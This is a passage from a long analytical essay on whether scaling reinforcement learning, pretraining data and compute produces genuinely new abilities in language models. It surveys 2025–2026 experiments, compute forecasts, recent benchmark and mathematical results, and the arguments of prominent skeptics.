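| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Better reliability on single functions can't explain these results. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model applied them correctly about 90 percent of the time. If a chain of three required only three correct applications, the model would have solved about 73 percent of such chains. Instead, it mostly ignored part of the chain or misread the order. After practice on pairs, it stopped ignoring parts of the chain, and most of its remaining errors came from misapplying single functions.

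The results at many attempts also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. On chains of five functions, a model trained on single functions and pairs led by 4 percentage points at one attempt and about 25 at 1,024. On one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve within a few attempts, the lead shrank with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier tests mostly used easier problems like these, so the models had little need to learn anything new.

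The skill of combining even carried over to Countdown, the number puzzle on which evolution strategies did well. Practice on strings alone raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17 percent to about 35 percent in a model that had already learned the basic Countdown skill, while a model without that skill failed completely.

Models of several sizes show a similar benefit. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69 percent, compared with 40 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78 and 58 percent.

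In other experiments, reinforcement learning alone did not get models to start combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples the model did not improve, although it could solve each part separately. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports that in program writing, reinforcement learning preserved the depth of combination that supervised examples had taught but did not increase it.

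A lack of early successes may explain part of this disagreement. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions was still below 3 percent accuracy after 80 million tokens. Supervised warm-up on combined functions raised accuracy to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent. The two stages together used half as many tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on easier chains of two functions. It had probably also seen many nested function calls in ordinary code, so pretraining may have supplied some of the skill that other models had to learn from worked examples.

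### Shortcuts that the base model did not write

Some of the best evidence from 2026 comes from a task in which the researchers controlled the pretraining and could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer on an artificial grammar of 20 symbols. One rule lets the model expand b into dff or contract dff back to b. The pretraining text contained only random chains of single expansions and contractions. In reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long string to one target symbol. It earned the reward for any properly formatted chain that ended in the right symbol, even if the steps in between were invalid.

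The harder problems required shortcuts, because solving them one contraction at a time took more than the model's limit of 256 tokens. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at both levels within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, then bae can be contracted directly to a, which never appeared as a single step in pretraining. By the end of training, the model had used most of its merged steps at earlier checkpoints too, so it had built up a stock of methods.

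Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then stalled, and it left many invalid shortcuts in place. The difference follows from the advantage formula. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then changes how often the model uses that step roughly in proportion to

k⁺ · (1 − n/G) − k⁻ · (n/G)

GRPO weights each attempt in proportion to its reward minus the group's average reward. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this difference is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If an invalid step appears in 2 successes and 9 failures, the differences for those attempts add up to 2 × 0.75 − 9 × 0.25 = −0.75, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, including the 2 that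 contain the invalid step.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They first trained it on worked examples to remove one gate at a time. After this training, it rarely solved problems that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 40 problems per level and 16 attempts per problem. Every solution used at least one valid merged step. On 7 of 9 circuits, the model also correctly applied a simplification that it had never seen or needed in training.

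This is good evidence of new combinations, because the researchers could check the steps. However, the base models scored zero partly because of the token limit. With more tokens, they might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. Reinforcement learning clearly taught the models a shorter method, but the experiment doesn't show that they couldn't have solved the problems without it.

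### Getting from no successes to some

Partial credit can help when a model never gets a problem entirely right. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built DELTA, a set of tasks that includes a puzzle about programming a factory to sort robots by their colored tapes. They invented the puzzle's programming language, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of these puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

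The model learned nothing from pass-or-fail rewards. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The score improved for about 100 training steps, then stalled with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 fully correct. When they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly. The final model solved essentially all of the test problems.

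Easier problems can also provide a start, but only if they are related to the hard ones. The hard puzzles required programs that detect a certain sequence of colors. Training on other pattern-matching puzzles led to nearly complete success, while training on similarly difficult puzzles that treated the colors as binary numbers did not. Partial credit also has limits: on a harder family of puzzles, partial-credit scores rose modestly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

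Cai and colleagues trained models in three rounds. In each round, a stronger model supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the weaker model could solve in 256 attempts, and the weaker model then practiced on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 in mathematics by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new methods may have come from the stronger model, so this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning would have found them alone. But the stronger model supplied only 60 solutions, while a typical run uses thousands of problems.

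Short runs can miss gains of this kind. In the grammar experiment, merged steps began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about 12,500. Stopping early would have made rejection fine-tuning look better. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 study which found that prolonged reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve on tasks where its base model did poorly, such as two-dimensional letter puzzles. But more training isn't always enough. In one run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 kept falling.

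### What pretraining has to supply

Pretraining usually draws on so much text that nobody can tell whether it already covered a given skill. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

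On problems of the lengths used in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches the results of Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, gave the most dependable gains, while easier and harder problems worked less well. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the problems they tested.

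Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the pretraining problems used a second story setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The arithmetic was the same, but pretraining included only problems with two operations in the second setting. When these made up 0.1 percent of the data or less, reinforcement learning on both settings didn't transfer the model's skill to the second. With 1 percent, it did, even on problems with 20 operations. But 1 percent of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, and many specialized subjects make up a much smaller share of web text. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute number of examples matters.

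The arrangement of the pretraining data matters as well as the amount. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two models on different texts. Each contraction appeared about as often in one text as in the other, but contractions followed one another more often in the second. The model trained on the second text learned many more merged steps during reinforcement learning.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured how the results of reinforcement learning depend on pretraining in chess. Its models, which had 5 million to 1 billion parameters, were pretrained on human games and then practiced on puzzles through reinforcement learning. A lower pretraining loss closely predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement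 learning grew from 5 to 32 percent as total compute increased. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same relationships between pretraining and later gains.

In chess, researchers can also estimate the probability that the model gives each legal move, which shows how training changes its preferences as well as its scores. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. In the larger models, pass@1 rose while pass@16 barely changed. Pass@16 can therefore stay the same even when the model improves on some problems and gets worse on others.

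### Skills with no clear precursor

There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning produces a skill when the model has none of its parts. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practicing features such as moving boxes and gravity separately, the model solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two of them in a new way. Its accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognizing starting conditions that make a ball's path repeat. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that accuracy on mathematics problems requiring a new strategy remained near zero in most settings.

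Measurements inside the models give conflicting evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose measured link to reasoning was near zero early in reinforcement learning but clearly positive by the end. It describes them as reasoning behaviors that training appears to build from scratch. But a new feature could also help a model use an existing skill more reliably.

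Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a 1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K and reached the opposite conclusion. The model's ability to represent reasoning mistakes internally hardly changed, while pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They take the high pass@256 as proof that the knowledge was already there. That is plausible for most of the problems, but when the base model already solves 94.5 percent of problems within 256 attempts, there is little room to detect a new skill.

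The failures on new strategies also support only limited conclusions. The bouncing-ball model had 4 billion parameters and trained for 300 steps, fewer than it took for performance on the factory puzzles to improve suddenly. Its failure is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't easily produce new strategies, but longer training with partial credit or related problems might still produce them.

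## How much scale is available and what recent models have reached

Longer reinforcement learning, larger models and more training text all require compute, and nobody can buy an unlimited amount. The third condition for scaling to add an ability is therefore that the ability appears at a scale between the largest run so far and the largest run that someone can afford.

### From 20 megawatts to 5 gigawatts

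The defender in the online argument about scaling measured this range by electric power. The system that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, drew about 20 megawatts (MW). The defender expected training systems to draw 5 gigawatts (GW), 250 times as much, by 2028 to 2030. Compute can grow by more than that because newer chips do more calculations per watt and companies can train for longer.

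The defender claimed that companies would build these systems soon, whether or not the resulting models were much better, so whatever chance scaling has of producing major new abilities falls mostly within those years. The defender did not forecast which abilities would appear. If every tenfold increase in compute has the same chance of producing one, a year of fourfold growth offers about four times the chance of a year of 1.4-fold growth, because a tenfold increase takes 20 months at the faster rate and almost seven years at the slower one. Growth will probably slow after 5 GW, since another factor of ten would require 50 GW, roughly a tenth of the electricity the United States uses. The argument covers only progress from scale, whereas someone could find a better training procedure in any year.

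In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by 2030. It considered several constraints separately:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site of 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at linked sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
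| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time needed for steps that must run in order | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute it estimated for GPT-4, were likely feasible. Power was the first limit and chips the second. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on about 800 trillion tokens of text. That is roughly 600 trillion words, somewhat more than the 500 trillion Epoch estimated for the whole indexed web.

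Increasing compute by a factor of 10,000 allows about 100 times as many parameters and 100 times as much data. With the exponent of 0.22 from *Olmo Hybrid*, both avoidable terms in the loss would fall to about 36 percent of their present size. If the data mixture stays the same, the training data would also contain 100 times as many examples of every rare task. That would be enough for an ability that now has a fiftieth of the examples it needs, but not for one that has a thousandth.

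By 2026, the growth in power was on course. The largest operating AI data center in Epoch's September 2026 ranking was Colossus 2, at 946 MW, about 47 times the power of the GPT-4 system. Power would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year to reach 5 GW by the end of 2030, or a little over twofold a year to reach it by the end of 2028. Chip supply has grown more slowly than the 2024 forecast might suggest. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The forecast started from training runs that grew fourfold a year, which compounds to 256-fold over four years, compared with 39-fold at the chip growth rate.

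A single company can grow its compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

### Benchmarks, open problems and office work

Scores on some very hard tests rose enormously between 2025 and 2026. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

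The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3 percent for that model and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

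AI systems also settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that the permanent of a square table of numbers, unlike its determinant, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size.

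On December 2, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces, which *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* covered that month. The counterexample is a bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero subspace and the whole space. Two days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that are topologically but not smoothly equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere, according to a December 2026 GeekRadar article. Nobody had found these solutions before, so the models can't have memorized them.

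Models have done less well at ordinary office work. Epoch's staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available points on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any of the tasks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

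That result is compatible with rapid progress, because a pass rate, like an exact-match score, can stay at zero while models make fewer errors. Fable 5.2 earned 82 percent of the points, 17 more than GPT-6.2 Astra, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analyzing a data center. But the remaining faults may be harder to train away than errors in a proof. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and no program can reliably check whether a report has picked out the right finding.

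### How much of the gain came from scale

These results show that recent training produced new abilities, but they don't show that scaling up the same procedure produced them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at most five times the estimate for GPT-4. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4's release, they would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026.

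Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and guesses that the run it has scheduled for January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic's figure may also be a poor guide to how much compute other companies use, because Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to the IT之家 article.

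Companies could probably afford to make these runs larger. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost of a run with half of GPT-3's compute at about $0.5 million. At that price, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $300 million, or 3 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. Companies also need chips for experiments, for generating training data and for serving customers.

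Much of the algorithmic progress happened after pretraining. Kaplan compares each model's pretraining loss with its score on an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Kaplan's article. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so their losses aren't comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
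|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 came from a larger pretraining run than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so better pretraining helped. OpenAI gained more, 15.5 and then 22 points, by using reinforcement learning to train the o1 and o3 models to reason at length, with almost no change in pretraining loss. Du and colleagues had found that models with the same pretraining loss had about the same abilities, but they compared models that had not yet had this kind of reinforcement learning.

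The timing of the gains supports the same conclusion. The best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* connects this with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Pretraining has since sped up too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Epoch's index has not sped up nearly that much, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes, and researchers disagree about why.

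The record of recent models is weak evidence about scaling a fixed procedure, because companies change the data, architecture, reinforcement learning and compute together between one model and the next. If the new model can do something the old one couldn't, an outsider can't tell whether the old procedure would have produced the same ability with the new amount of compute. Someone would have to run the old procedure at the new scale to find out, and a company has little reason to pay for a model it expects to be worse.

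Magic's own runs come closer to such a test. With one recipe, the loss on unfamiliar mathematics problems fell from 0.890 bits per byte at about 10²¹ FLOP to 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 with successive tenfold increases in compute. The loss kept falling over this thousandfold range, although the last increase lowered it about half as much as the one before. The same recipe matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. These results measure only loss, so they don't show which abilities the models gained.

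### Why better algorithms may still need large runs

Scale still matters. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The comparison of LSTMs with transformers showed that an algorithmic improvement can help more as training runs grow, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that a shortage of compute would therefore make better algorithms less useful and also harder to discover.

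Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But on the 2025 budget, the new algorithms only match what the old ones would have achieved with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. The remaining factor of 1.33 appears only when the new algorithms are combined with the larger budget. Davidson expects this effect to be small between models a year apart, but it can be very large over a decade.

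The share of progress attributed to algorithms also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, because the design improves efficiency by the same factor of two at every size. A single figure for the algorithmic share, such as the 60 or 80 percent suggested in *My picture of the present in AI*, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

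These estimates often count data as part of "algorithms". Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public recipes and public text collections of 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models and optimizers. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of that work kept large runs from breaking down, which is the first condition, and tests on small models can't measure that benefit. Better data may also help large networks less, because they have room to learn from mediocre text too.

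### What the skeptics deny

Several prominent researchers doubt that scaling will lead to human-level AI, but they differ on which necessary condition is unmet. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, objects to the architecture. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, describes his alternative. A network would predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every word or pixel, and a second system would act and learn from the consequences.

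If LeCun means that no weights would let a language model reason about the world as people do, he is denying the second condition. That is hard to defend, because the theorems on written steps show that a transformer that can write and reread enough text can imitate any computer. He has a better case if he means that training a model to predict text won't find those weights, which is compatible with all three conditions. The evidence on this claim is mixed. The Othello network formed a representation of the board, but Transformer's article also describes a network that predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly while its internal map of the city contained impossible routes.

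David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, objects to relying on human data. His new company aims to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating people, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess without studying human games. This amounts to denying the part of the first condition that requires the data to cover the ability or its components. The recent proofs count against a strong version of this objection, since models that began with human text went on to solve problems that no human had solved. The objection has more force in areas where answers can't be checked quickly.

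Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes closest to denying the third condition. He describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects a return to research, because he thinks runs are already so large that just enlarging them again won't transform the results. Kaplan's account supports the expectation of a return to research. It doesn't show that further scaling would yield no new capabilities, because most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a two-thousandth of the compute that Epoch thought possible by 2030. Sutskever also expects the new research to use very large computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 percent.

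Other critics point to the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, argues that such a model can recombine what it has stored but can't have truly new ideas. The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is hard to reconcile with his claim, unless recombining known ideas can also produce something new.

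The objection is stronger when it is limited to memory. Someone who reads and hears 20,000 words on each of 250 working days takes in about 6.7 million tokens in a year, 26 times as much as a context of 256,000 tokens can hold. A model with fixed weights and no other memory can't represent everything in that experience, so the second condition fails for this ability. Engineers can let the model keep notes or retrain it, perhaps on exercises it prepares itself.

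Retraining a model may take far more examples than a person needs. Transformer's article compares the 50 hours of supervised driving Florida requires of learners with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's distance. Part of the difference comes from what people bring to the first lesson, including years of watching traffic and whatever evolution built into their brains. But an office job may offer only a few hundred examples of each kind of decision. If a model needs 100,000 times as many, the third condition fails for that job however much power is available, unless the model can apply what it learned elsewhere.
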